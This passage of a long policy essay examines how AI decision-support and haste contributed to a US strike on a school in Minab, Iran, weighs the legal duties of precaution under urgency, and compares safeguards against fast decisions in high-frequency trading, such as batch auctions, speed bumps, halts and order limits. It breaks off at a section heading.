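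The target then went through reviews, which in US practice involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and the crews who launch the weapons. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that people would also have rechecked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had looked odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite pictures. It is unclear whether anyone did. Confidence that the site was military stayed high at every stage.

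Several reviews in a row can protect well against error if the reviewers work independently. If five reviewers each had an even chance of independently noticing an error, only one error in 32 would get past all of them. But if all five judge the target by the same incorrect record, the fifth is no more likely to notice the error than the first. Each approval may even make the next reviewer more confident.

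A civilian-harm team might have given a more independent view. The Pentagon had built up such teams after the Kabul strike to map where civilians were and suggest less dangerous ways of attacking. About 200 people once worked on the mission, but the Pentagon cut it by roughly 90% under Hegseth. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign.

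Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because the team was left out of planning, according to the Los Angeles Times. Its review was not mandatory but had become routine. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who said the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm across the previous year's strikes. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the Minab strike in particular followed naturally from the staff cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The Los Angeles Times, however, says it is unclear whether the team's checks would have been enough to raise questions about the site.

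The no-strike list, which names protected sites such as schools and hospitals, was not a reliable safeguard. Wes Bryant, who joined the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told AP that people there knew the list was out of date. The problem predated the cuts, which stopped the center's work to update the list.

### Whether to blame the data, the software or the schedule

The former officials who spoke to Albergotti blamed the many people who build target lists. They said these analysts missed the changes in the pictures, missed public information about the school, or failed to put it in the database. Reuters found the school just by looking through Iranian business listings. Lawfare also argues that the fault lies with how the Pentagon selects targets, whether or not it uses AI.

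History supports them, since US forces made this kind of mistake before they had Maven. After they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin", according to TRT World.

Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because software can compare far more pictures than people can. That is true only if someone has set up the software to make the comparison. Maven was central to the process, but the strike still went ahead. His article appeared in March, six months before Bloomberg published what members of the inquiry had found.

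Those officials said some staff at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. If they took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound, they made an omission error, which is a form of automation bias.

Such a belief could be dangerous even if Maven did everything its makers had promised. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records are wrong, and staff think the software flags 90% of wrong records. They would expect only five mistakes among the 955 unflagged records, or about 0.5%. If the software does not look for such mistakes at all, 5% of the unflagged records are wrong, almost ten times the rate staff expect.

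A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that others are responsible for the data in Maven and for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence the software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

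The denial is better supported for the error in the record than for the rest of the process. No published evidence shows that AI chose the school by itself, and the false classification was there before the record reached Maven. But the site came out of Maven as a recommended target for the first day. Even if the software had no faults, it could have helped people act on the bad record sooner, though it is not known how much it contributed to that ranking.

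CNN's account is hard to reconcile with this one, in which staff waited for a warning that never came. According to CNN, the targeting platform was already displaying alerts about old records, and commanders set them aside. Perhaps the alerts appeared in the database and the staff who used Maven did not see them, or perhaps senior commanders saw warnings that others did not. The difference matters for any remedy, since adding an alert to Maven would do little good if commanders had already dismissed an old one. The unpublished report may settle the question.

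The schedule explains why a known gap stayed open. The New York Times (2026) noted in March that information sometimes goes unverified in a fast-moving situation, such as the opening days of a war. That is a fair excuse for a country under attack, but the United States was starting this war and could choose when it began.

Planners struck so many targets at once because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. The Guard's navy was a high priority because it can threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and boats, missiles and crews can leave a base once a war begins. These reasons for speed did not apply to the school building, which had no military use and could not move.

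The three explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. According to every account, the record was wrong. Bloomberg's and CNN's sources both say that haste kept people from correcting it. Excessive trust in Maven is also a plausible cause, but there is less evidence for it, mainly what officials in the inquiry told Bloomberg about some staff's expectations.

### What a slower review would have caught

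More time would have helped only if staff had used it to check information outside the target's record. The judgements below are estimates based on what reporters have established about the site.

| Check | What it required | Would it have revealed the school? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the target record again | A few minutes | No |
| Consult the no-strike list | A few minutes | Doubtful, because the list was out of date |
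| Search public sources for the site | A few minutes | Probably |
| Compare new satellite pictures with old ones | Recent pictures and someone to study them | Probably |
| Find the analyst's note from 2019 | A link between two systems, or someone who knew where to look | Yes |
| Consult the civilian-harm team | Enough staff, and a place in the planning | Unclear |

A lawyer who spent a week reviewing the same target record would probably have approved the strike, as a hurried one did, but an analyst with a recent image might have stopped it in minutes. Connecting the two intelligence systems would have taken longer than any final review allows, but the Pentagon had almost seven years to do it between the note and the war.

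The alerts in the database gave planners a practical way to choose which targets to check. If all 1,000 targets had been fixed sites with old records, and each had needed half an hour for a public search and a look at new pictures, 21 analysts could have checked them all in three eight-hour days. Albergotti writes that thousands of people collect the intelligence and study the pictures behind such lists. Some of them were busy with mobile launchers, and half an hour may be too little for a complicated site, but at two hours per site, 84 analysts could have done the work in the same three days.

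If those analysts were not available, commanders could have left the unverified buildings off the first day's list and attacked everything else on time. They would have risked letting some boats and equipment escape from bases that were in use. They could also have struck the confirmed parts of the Minab base on the first morning and delayed only the strike on the building whose purpose nobody had checked.

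## What law and ethics ask of urgent decisions

The staff who prepared the Minab strike were short of time, but a UN mission still called the American conduct reckless. International humanitarian law, the rules on how armed forces may fight, determines how far haste can excuse a wrongful attack. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but both accept its definition of a military objective as customary law. The US Law of War Manual also requires many of the precautions that the protocol does.

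### Three rules for an attacker

The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at military objectives, such as enemy fighters, their weapons, and buildings that contribute effectively to military action. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be "excessive" compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no formula for weighing the two, so a commander has to judge each case. Destroying a rocket launcher while it is firing on a town justifies more risk to nearby civilians than destroying it in a repair yard.

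Article 57 also requires precautions. Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians, and whoever plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian, and warn civilians when circumstances permit.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty to verify covers every step at which a mistake could endanger civilians. Staff may correctly identify a weapons factory, but pilots may still bomb a similar civilian factory if they fly too high to tell the two apart. Software that picks out people adds a step, because it must first classify someone as a fighter, often from indirect signs such as frequent changes of phone, and later find the same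 person. If each of these two steps were right 90% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, both would be right only 81% of the time.

Lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. A commander who took proper precautions and was still wrong has not broken the law. But ignorance is not always a defence. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal wrote, in a passage Wolf quotes, that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets.

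In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, lists the US manual's examples of precautions, which include checking locations against no-strike lists and reviewing previously approved targets "at reasonable intervals". A hurried reviewer may therefore act reasonably in relying on a ten-year-old record, but the headquarters acts unreasonably by leaving it unchecked all that time.

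### Whether "feasible" shrinks when the pace rises

States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, after considering military and humanitarian needs. Algeria's declaration on joining the treaty, which WIPO reproduces, also refers to the information and means available at the time. A crew under fire doesn't have to wait for new satellite pictures.

Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, which can include slower operations or fewer targets reviewed. Wolf's example is a measure that halves the number of people whom software wrongly marks as targets. On a list of 1,000 people, it would save 100 civilians from being marked if 20% of the list were civilians, but only five if 1% were. A delay might therefore be justified for the first list but not for the second.

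If delay counts against a check under this test, a headquarters could make almost any check infeasible by adopting a fast enough schedule. Article 57 does not distinguish between a pace the enemy sets and one the attacker chooses.

Lawyers disagree about how much to allow for speed. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that the pace of a battle strongly affects how staff verify targets and what counts as reasonable. Ezekannagha thinks the law requires more precautions when staff plan a strike in advance than when artillery crews return fire, but adds that the law sets no minimum beyond what is feasible.

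Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey take a stricter view in *The 'Need' for Speed* (2024). They argue that constant care is a continuing duty and that forces can make decisions too fast to take precautions, with or without AI. They quote a source who told the Israeli magazine +972 that forces sometimes saved time by shelling a wide area around a phone signal, when a little more work would have located the target more precisely.

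The stricter view is more convincing when the attacker has chosen the pace, and Wolf's own test supports it. A schedule matters only for what it achieves, so the burden of a check is whatever the force would lose by making it. If a two-hour check delays a strike on a bridge that the enemy will not need until next week, the force loses almost nothing, however tight the schedule. If enemy tanks will reach the bridge in an hour, the same check could let them cross. A surprise attack may require the force to hit all its targets at once, but removing one doubtful building from a list of several hundred would rarely spoil the surprise.

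The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility contain a similar principle. A state can sometimes plead necessity to excuse breaking an obligation, but not if it contributed to the emergency. That rule doesn't govern Article 57, so it is only an analogy.

Software can also make more checks feasible, so a force that buys it to go faster may be legally required to do more. If comparing old and new pictures takes ten minutes instead of a day, a commander has less excuse for skipping the comparison. Ezekannagha asks whether someone who fails to understand or use such a tool has assessed the available information in good faith. Schmitt thinks failing to use one could, in some circumstances, breach the duty to take precautions.

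Lawyers may also have to do most of their work before urgent decisions arise, on the rules and settings that staff apply later. In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021), General Mike Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, recalled that a lawyer had always stood beside the map when commanders decided on strikes. He warned that in a future war, commanders might not have 30 seconds to consult one.

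The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, accepts that staff may use software to help identify targets and estimate civilian harm. But its *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) says that when the law requires a decision, the software's output "can inform but must not replace human judgement". Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, doubt that practice matches this principle. They argue that systems described as mere aids increasingly affect which targets staff identify, select and nominate, and can exclude people from legally significant decisions. Schmitt also insists that people must decide, and the disagreement is about whether someone with very little time is really deciding.

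### Urgency from a threat and urgency from a plan

In 1841 the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that a state claiming self-defence must show a need "leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lack of time is part of this justification, which makes sense only if the defender did not cause the shortage.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent shortages of time from those induced by an organisation. Leaders who receive a nuclear warning are inherently short of time because a missile usually arrives within 30 minutes of launch. By contrast, a source told +972 that Israeli staff working on targets in Gaza worked quickly because they felt judged by how many targets they produced.

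A hypothetical case shows which checks imposed urgency allows a commander to skip. A rocket launcher in a farmyard has just fired on a town, and its crew needs six minutes to reload. Shells take one minute to reach the farm, so the opposing battery commander has at most five minutes to decide. Software recommends firing at once. Checking the no-strike list takes ten seconds and pointing a nearby drone at the farmhouse takes two minutes, so the commander has time for both checks and should make them. If the drone shows a family in the yard, the commander has almost three minutes left to weigh the danger to them against the danger to the town. Finding out who normally lives at the farm would take an hour, and the law does not require the commander to wait that long while people in the town are at risk.

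In a second constructed case, a headquarters wants four reviewers to get through 480 names in an eight-hour shift, which allows four minutes per name. One name belongs to a junior supply officer who sleeps in the same flat every night. A reviewer could find out in 20 minutes who lives on the other floors. The officer threatens nobody tonight and will be there tomorrow, so the only deadline is the quota. The headquarters could allow 20 minutes per name by using 20 reviewers or by cutting the list to 96 names a shift. Either choice has a drawback, but for this officer it is probably no more than a day's delay. The check is feasible by Wolf's test, and the headquarters can't blame the enemy for the hurry.

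Many decisions combine the two kinds of urgency. A patrol ambushed in a village has little time because it is under enemy fire, even if its own generals chose to attack that day. The patrol leader can fairly plead urgency, but the generals cannot if they could have foreseen a fight in the village and taken precautions to protect the people living there.

A fleeting opportunity can also create a real deadline without a threat. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is responsible for many deaths and is about to leave for an unknown place. The commander is also in secret talks about a ceasefire, and a strike would probably end them. In British practice, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser says whether it should go ahead. Someone still has to decide before the commander leaves, but losing a chance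 to strike is a weaker reason to cut the discussion short than exposing a town to rockets.

Software can also make a situation look urgent when it isn't. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story based on existing technology, an automated translation of a text message contains the words "launching soon". This triggers an emergency procedure that gives an analyst three minutes to review the evidence against the sender. The deadline depends on a translation that may be wrong, and no translator is available to check it. Staff therefore need to check the evidence for an emergency before they use the emergency to justify skipping other checks.

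Amoroso and colleagues have a related worry about nuclear warnings. AI might detect a launch sooner, but leaders would have to verify its warning because a false alarm could be disastrous. If detection came three minutes earlier and verification took five minutes longer, they would have two minutes less to decide.

### Whether approval in seconds is judgement

Bo and Dorsey argue, as do Amoroso and colleagues, that approval given in seconds can be an empty formality. The person approving is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, which requires considering whether its recommendation is right. One of +972's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the speed and scale of military systems must not exceed their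 users' cognitive capacities. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Schmitt replies that the 20 seconds cover one step in a longer process, and that other people assess a target before anyone attacks it. He adds that staff can verify some targets, such as a rocket launcher, very quickly. Israel's army describes Lavender as a database that analysts consult, and says staff do not treat its output as a list of approved targets.

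Schmitt is right that the length of a check doesn't settle whether it was adequate. It matters more whether the check could reveal the mistake. Suppose software marks 1,000 people, of whom 90 are civilian men and ten are civilian women. Confirming that each person is male removes the women but leaves the 90 civilian men on the list, whether the check takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. Schmitt's defence therefore depends on the other steps, which outsiders can't inspect. The experiments on hurried reviewers give some reason for doubt, because people under time pressure followed bad advice more often when they saw it before forming their own view.

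A longer review does not solve the "triage trap" that War on the Rocks (2026) describes, in which software determines which options a commander sees. A commander may spend an hour comparing three possible strikes without considering whether to surround the building, because that option never appeared on the screen. People would need to think about such alternatives earlier, when they decide what the software should offer.

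### Who answers for a strike

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody can fairly answer for what a learning machine does. Decision-support systems can create a similar problem even though a person approves each strike. The programmer didn't choose the target, the analyst trusted the software, and the officer trusted the analyst. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency as distributed among people and networked systems in several places. Amoroso and colleagues write that an officer who wrongly overrules the software may be blamed personally, while one who follows it can blame the machine.

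The ICRC and the military lawyers reply that people remain responsible. The ICRC says in a submission to the UN that humans must judge whether the attacks they plan, decide on or carry out are lawful, and that they remain accountable for those judgements. Schmitt adds that a state is responsible for its armed forces even when soldiers exceed their authority.

This reply only partly closes the gap. A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual has committed a crime. Convicting someone of a war crime generally requires proof that they acted with intent or knowledge or, in some courts, recklessness. Suppose five officers each spend a minute on a target, and each honestly believes that another has checked it when nobody has. It may be impossible to convict any of them. The general who allowed them a minute each may bear the most moral responsibility, despite never having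 seen the target.

CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that accountability has to begin with the data, the testing and the incentives that reward speed. In October 2026 the ICRC's blog published an article by Rosa Villar Orero on whether companies that supply the software could be liable under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court.

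### Whether ease leads to more killing

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that producing targets faster and in larger numbers erodes moral restraint. Bo and Dorsey, discussing this argument, add that people have an action bias, a tendency to act even when waiting would be better. They cite a report that Israel's army used to produce 50 targets a year and that Gospel could produce more than 100 a day. One source told +972 that after calling off an attack, staff moved on to the next because "the targets never end". Jones and Kinsella, writing for CNA, suggest that AI could also lower the threshold for going to war.

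Amoroso and colleagues accept that producing more targets does not by itself break international law. Schmitt notes that Hamas's armed wing had 30,000 to 40,000 members when the war began, so a long list of lawful targets was possible. People also decided how to use the lists. According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli army, not the software, set the limit on civilian deaths, accepting up to 20 for one low-ranking fighter. The army disputes parts of the magazine's reporting.

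The number of attacks still matters because lawyers assess proportionality for each attack separately. The same limit of 20 civilian deaths per attack would permit up to 1,000 deaths in 50 attacks and up to 100,000 in 5,000. When staff needed weeks to find each target, the shortage of targets also limited total deaths. If software ends that shortage, commanders have to decide when to stop. There is much less evidence that AI makes countries more willing to start wars, since leaders have many other reasons to start or avoid one.

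### Lives that speed can save

Schmitt argues that software such as Gospel and Lavender can help protect civilians. It can find information that an overloaded analyst would miss, update old data sooner and leave more time to examine a target. If staff know which part of a building the enemy uses, they may be able to choose a weapon that spares the rest. Ezekannagha argues that such tools can improve verification when artillery fires back at enemy guns. A faster response can also save soldiers from another salvo.

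Critics doubt that armed forces will get these benefits. Viveros Álvarez argues in the ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) that the systems' failings are permanent and could increase civilian suffering. Bo and Dorsey recommend "tactical patience" because waiting lets a unit see and understand more and develop more options. Israel's Lavender system reportedly makes errors in about 10% of cases, and Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel accepted that it was virtually certain to attack people it had no right to attack.

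The argument from certainty is too broad, because a rule against any virtual certainty of error would forbid every large campaign, however careful. Even with an error rate of 1%, a campaign of 1,000 strikes has a 99.996% chance of including at least one mistake, if the errors are independent. A more useful question is whether the attacker could feasibly have reduced the error rate. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason for software to misidentify civilians more often than people do, but public evidence doesn't show which makes fewer such errors in war.

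The humanitarian case also depends on how commanders use the time they save. If they spend it all on more targets, no target gets a more careful check.

### Fairness and waste in fast trading

Michael Lewis's *Flash Boys* (2014) popularized the complaint that fast traders exploit everyone else. Anyone who can pay may rent space next to an exchange's computers, but this doesn't help someone saving for retirement. Unequal resources don't necessarily make a market unfair, though. An investor who spends all night studying company accounts also gains an advantage. The complaint is stronger against latency arbitrage, because the winner hasn't discovered anything its rivals don't know.

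The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained in 1971 how information can be valuable to one person but worthless to society. Someone who learns early what everyone will soon know can profit at other people's expense without adding to what the economy produces. But a discovery that nobody would otherwise have made can lead people to produce better things. By this standard, paying for a microwave tower that delivers prices a few milliseconds sooner is mostly a waste, while research into whether a company's new drug works may not be.

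Waste and unfairness are separate complaints. In the earlier model, trading firms spent all of the 3 cents a minute that investors paid on speed, so the money was wasted. If a few firms could shut rivals out and spend only 1 cent a minute, they would keep 2 cents as profit, which would be less wasteful but arguably less fair.

Fast firms answer that exchanges reward speed because it serves investors. Ranking equally priced offers by time of arrival encourages firms to post good offers early, and the Stockholm upgrade suggests that quick updates can make trading cheaper. This is a good defence of firms that use speed to keep their offers up to date, but not of firms that only take other firms' outdated offers. In London, taking outdated offers cost investors a small amount, and they got little or nothing in return.

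### Who answers for an algorithm's trades

Courts can often trace an algorithm's conduct to a person's instructions. In 2015 a US jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. His software placed and withdrew orders in fractions of a second, but its programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would work like a decoy. The software's speed was no defence because Coscia had formed the intention before any trade took place.

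Contract disputes are harder to judge, because a court may need to know what someone believed when a trade took place. In April 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine let the trading firm B2C2's software sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2, after considering what the firm's programmer had known when writing the software. One judge dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who saw the prices would have recognised a mistake at once. The majority's approach protects a firm from blame for events its programmer didn't foresee, but also lets the firm profit from an obvious mistake because no person was watching.

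A firm can also be liable when nobody intended any harm. Knight Capital paid a $12 million penalty for inadequate controls, on top of its trading losses. This liability resembles a state's responsibility for an unlawful strike, but Knight bore most of the damage itself. The prospect of such a loss gives a trading firm a strong reason to test its software, whereas a headquarters that hurries its reviewers puts most of the risk on people who live near the targets.

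### What money can put right

After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but some people who sold far too cheaply that day still had to bear the loss. A broker can also repay a customer for a faulty order. Armed forces sometimes pay the families of civilians they have killed, but money cannot reverse a death the way it can make up for a financial loss.

Most investors also choose to take part in the stock market. They can avoid shares altogether or trade so rarely that races between fast traders cost them little. Workers whose employers pick their pension funds have less choice, though they lose only a tiny amount on any single trade. Civilians near a military target have not agreed to the risk, and many cannot leave. Volunteer soldiers have accepted some danger, but conscripts have had little choice.

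A trading firm can tolerate many mistakes in exchange for speed. It can sensibly run an algorithm that loses money on 49% of its trades if it earns enough on the other 51%, because the gains and losses go into the same account. A commander can't offset a wrong strike with correct ones, because nine correct strikes do nothing for a family killed by the tenth. Compensation can repair much of the harm from a hasty trade, but civilians in war depend on the checks that people make before a strike.

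## Rules and designs that slow or check fast decisions

Exchanges and their regulators have tried for years to slow trading, or to halt it when something goes wrong, and researchers have measured the results of some of these attempts. Armed forces have less evidence to draw on, because most proposals for checking AI-assisted targeting date from 2026, after the Minab strike.

### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim, whose model explains why trading firms race, also proposed a way to end the race. In their design, called frequent batch auctions, an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to anyone. It would then find the price at which supply meets demand and carry out all of that auction's trades at that price. If several new orders tied at the price, the exchange would share the trades among them instead of favouring whoever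 came first.

In the earlier example, the fund's shares jump in value from $50.00 to $50.04 while a trading firm is still offering 100 of them at $50.01. Suppose the firm's cancellation arrives too late for the auction and three rivals want the shares.

| Order | Arrival, in milliseconds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated offer to sell 100 | Already there | At least $50.01 |
| Firm A, to buy 100 | 2 | At most $50.02 |
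| Firm B, to buy 100 | 31 | At most $50.03 |
| Firm C, to buy 100 | 88 | At most $50.04 |

At $50.02 the buyers want 300 shares, and at $50.03 they want 200, but only 100 are for sale. At $50.04 only C is still willing to buy, so supply equals demand and C gets the shares, although C's order arrived last. The seller receives what the shares are worth. In a continuous market, A would have bought them at $50.01 and made $3.

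C makes no profit either, but a firm that bids less risks being outbid by a cent. If all three stopped at $50.03, they would share a profit of $1.

Speed still matters at the very end of the interval, when a fast firm's order may arrive in time but a slower firm's cancellation may not. A lead of 79 microseconds, the length of the average London race, would make a difference only if the news came in the last 79 microseconds. With an interval of a tenth of a second, that would be about one piece of news in 1,270. Even then, two equally fast firms would have to compete on price.

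Eric Aldrich and Kristian López Vargas compared continuous trading with batch auctions in a laboratory market in 2020. With batch auctions, participants sniped outdated quotes less often, spent less on speed and traded more cheaply. Evidence from real exchanges is thinner. Cboe Europe runs auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second, but alongside continuous trading. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had held auctions every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

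Batch auctions make trading harder for firms that buy in one market and sell in another to limit their risk, because they can't be sure of the first price until the auction ends. Exchanges also have a reason to resist batch auctions, since they sell fast connections and data feeds that would be worth much less if traders didn't have to compete on speed.

### Speed bumps

A speed bump delays some messages but lets trading continue without breaks. The best-known one is at the US exchange IEX, where incoming orders pass through about 61 kilometres of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. IEX's own computer receives prices from other exchanges without that delay.

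The delay protects offers whose prices IEX itself updates. An investor can ask IEX to keep an offer halfway between the best buying and selling prices in the country. When those prices change, IEX's computer moves the offer at once, so a sniper's order arrives too late to trade at the old price. An offer at a fixed price isn't protected, because its owner's cancellation goes through the same coil as the sniper's order. IEX later added an order type that moves automatically when a formula predicts a price change. The trading firm Citadel Securities went to court to stop it and lost in 2022.

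Other exchanges have tried to delay only the orders that take someone else's offer. If a sniper's order has to wait a millisecond while cancellations go through immediately, a firm that can react within that millisecond avoids the loss. But the firm can also withdraw its offer from ordinary investors. When someone buys on several exchanges at once, the firm may see the other trades and cancel its offer on the delayed exchange before the buyer's order goes through.

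Toronto's Alpha exchange introduced a delay of this kind in 2015, lasting a random one to three milliseconds. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf, 2017) concluded that it helped firms posting offers on Alpha but made trading more expensive across the Canadian market. A Bank of Canada study, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), found no evidence that trading costs across the market had changed. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so neither study could completely separate the effect of the delay from that of the fees.

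Aquilina and colleagues list five speed-bump proposals that regulators had to rule on between 2015 and 2019, and note that there is still no broad consensus on which rules are appropriate. The SEC approved IEX's proposal but in 2020 rejected one from Cboe for a four-millisecond delay on incoming orders that would take an offer. NYSE American copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later.

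### Price bands and trading halts

Regulators rely on price bands and halts during a crash, while batch auctions and speed bumps are meant for ordinary days. After the crash of 2010, when some shares sold for a cent, US exchanges adopted Limit Up-Limit Down. A computer averages the price of each share's trades over the previous five minutes and blocks trades too far from that average. The limit is 5% for most large companies during most of the day, so if a share has averaged $40, nobody can sell it below $38. If sellers are still stuck at the limit after 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

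Some halts also apply to the whole market. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% threshold triggered halts four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

On 24 August 2015, however, the bands for individual securities produced almost 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many were funds that hold a basket of shares. Pauses in some of those shares made the funds harder to trade, because traders struggled to value a basket without reliable prices for everything in it.

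China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. Falling prices triggered both on two of the first four trading days, and on the second of those days the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the system. Investors probably rushed to sell as the market neared the first limit because they feared being locked in, and after the pause a further fall of only two percentage points was enough to close the market.

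### Limits on each firm's orders

A trading halt protects the market after prices have moved, while the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange. Brokers' software must reject orders that would exceed a customer's preset credit limit or whose price or size looks like a mistake. Brokers must control these checks themselves and review them regularly.

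European Union rules in force since 2018 add limits on how many messages a firm may send and how often an algorithm may repeat a trade without a person's approval. Firms must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The limits that stop orders automatically matter more than the alert, because a firm failing at Knight Capital's average speed of $2.5 million a second could take on $12.5 million in unwanted positions in those five seconds, before anyone saw the alert.

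Knight was already subject to the American rule when it failed in 2012, so having a rule was not enough. Warnings can fail too. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. A hard limit in Citigroup's software blocked $255 billion of it. For the rest, the software displayed 711 warnings in a window that showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader clicked past them. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

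Cancelling all orders has its own risks. The firm still holds whatever it has already bought, and if many firms cancel at once, buyers disappear, as they did in 2010.

These limits work the same way whether a fixed rule or a neural network produced the order. More recently, regulators have also begun to worry that many AI systems will act alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models might take similar positions and all sell in a crisis. It also said a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. Limits on individual firms can't prevent many firms from selling at once. If 100 firms may each sell $50 million, together they can sell $5 billion, more than the fund that helped set off the 2010 crash was selling, without any of them breaking a limit.

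Some regulators have since tightened the rules on automated trading. From July 2025, China's stock exchanges have classed an account as high-frequency if it sends 300 orders and cancellations in a second or 20,000 in a day, and they can charge it higher fees. India's regulator decided in February 2025 that exchanges must be able to shut off each retail trading algorithm separately. Under the same rules, anyone selling a "black box" algorithm, whose logic the customer can't see, must register as a research analyst.

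### Making a warning binding

Target vetting is the closest military equivalent to a pre-trade check. It tests whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current. US targeting staff already do this, but a commander in a hurry can accept an old check.

The older intelligence on Iranian targets came from the Modernized Integrated Database and its planned replacement, MARS, which uses AI, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports CNN's finding that commanders set aside the target-development platform's alerts about old records. They could do this because the software let them continue, as the Citigroup trader's software did.

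An expiry date for each record would be stricter. Once the date passed, the software would keep the target off the strike list until somebody rechecked the record or a named officer signed an exception. If one military building in 200 passes into civilian use each year, as in the earlier example, about 49 of 1,000 records last checked ten years ago would be wrong. Checking every record once a year would keep the number of wrong records to about five at most. At half an hour each, the yearly checks would take 500 hours, or about three months of one analyst's time.

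Different facts need different expiry dates. A launcher's recorded position may expire in minutes, and a building's recorded use perhaps after a year. An officer could still sign 1,000 exceptions at once, but an inquiry could then start with the officer's name and the number of exceptions signed.

### Matching the approval to the risk

Requiring a senior officer to approve every strike can be very slow. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that the four-star head of US Central Command had to approve every bomb. Deptula says the United States missed a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of these restrictions. Planners told Deptula that in 2015 approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because for some targets they had to be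 certain that no civilian would be harmed.

Tiered approval would reserve the slow procedure for the riskiest strikes. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 targets and spends two minutes reviewing each of 700 in open country, 15 minutes on each of 250 near other buildings, and two hours on each of 50 in crowded districts. Review would take about 186 hours in total, compared with 2,000 if every target got two hours.

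The weakness is that somebody has to sort the targets first. US records listed the Minab school as part of a military base, so it might well have gone into a quick tier. Staff would need to sort targets using a recent picture of the surroundings or a map from another source, not the record they are supposed to be checking.

Reviewers who specialise in civilian harm can supply that second view if they have enough staff and a role in planning. At Central Command in February, they had neither. An official told the magazine in 2025 that the Trump administration wanted to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence but needed Congress to change the law first. The center has lost most of its staff, which has had much the same effect as closing it.

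### Software that looks for reasons not to strike

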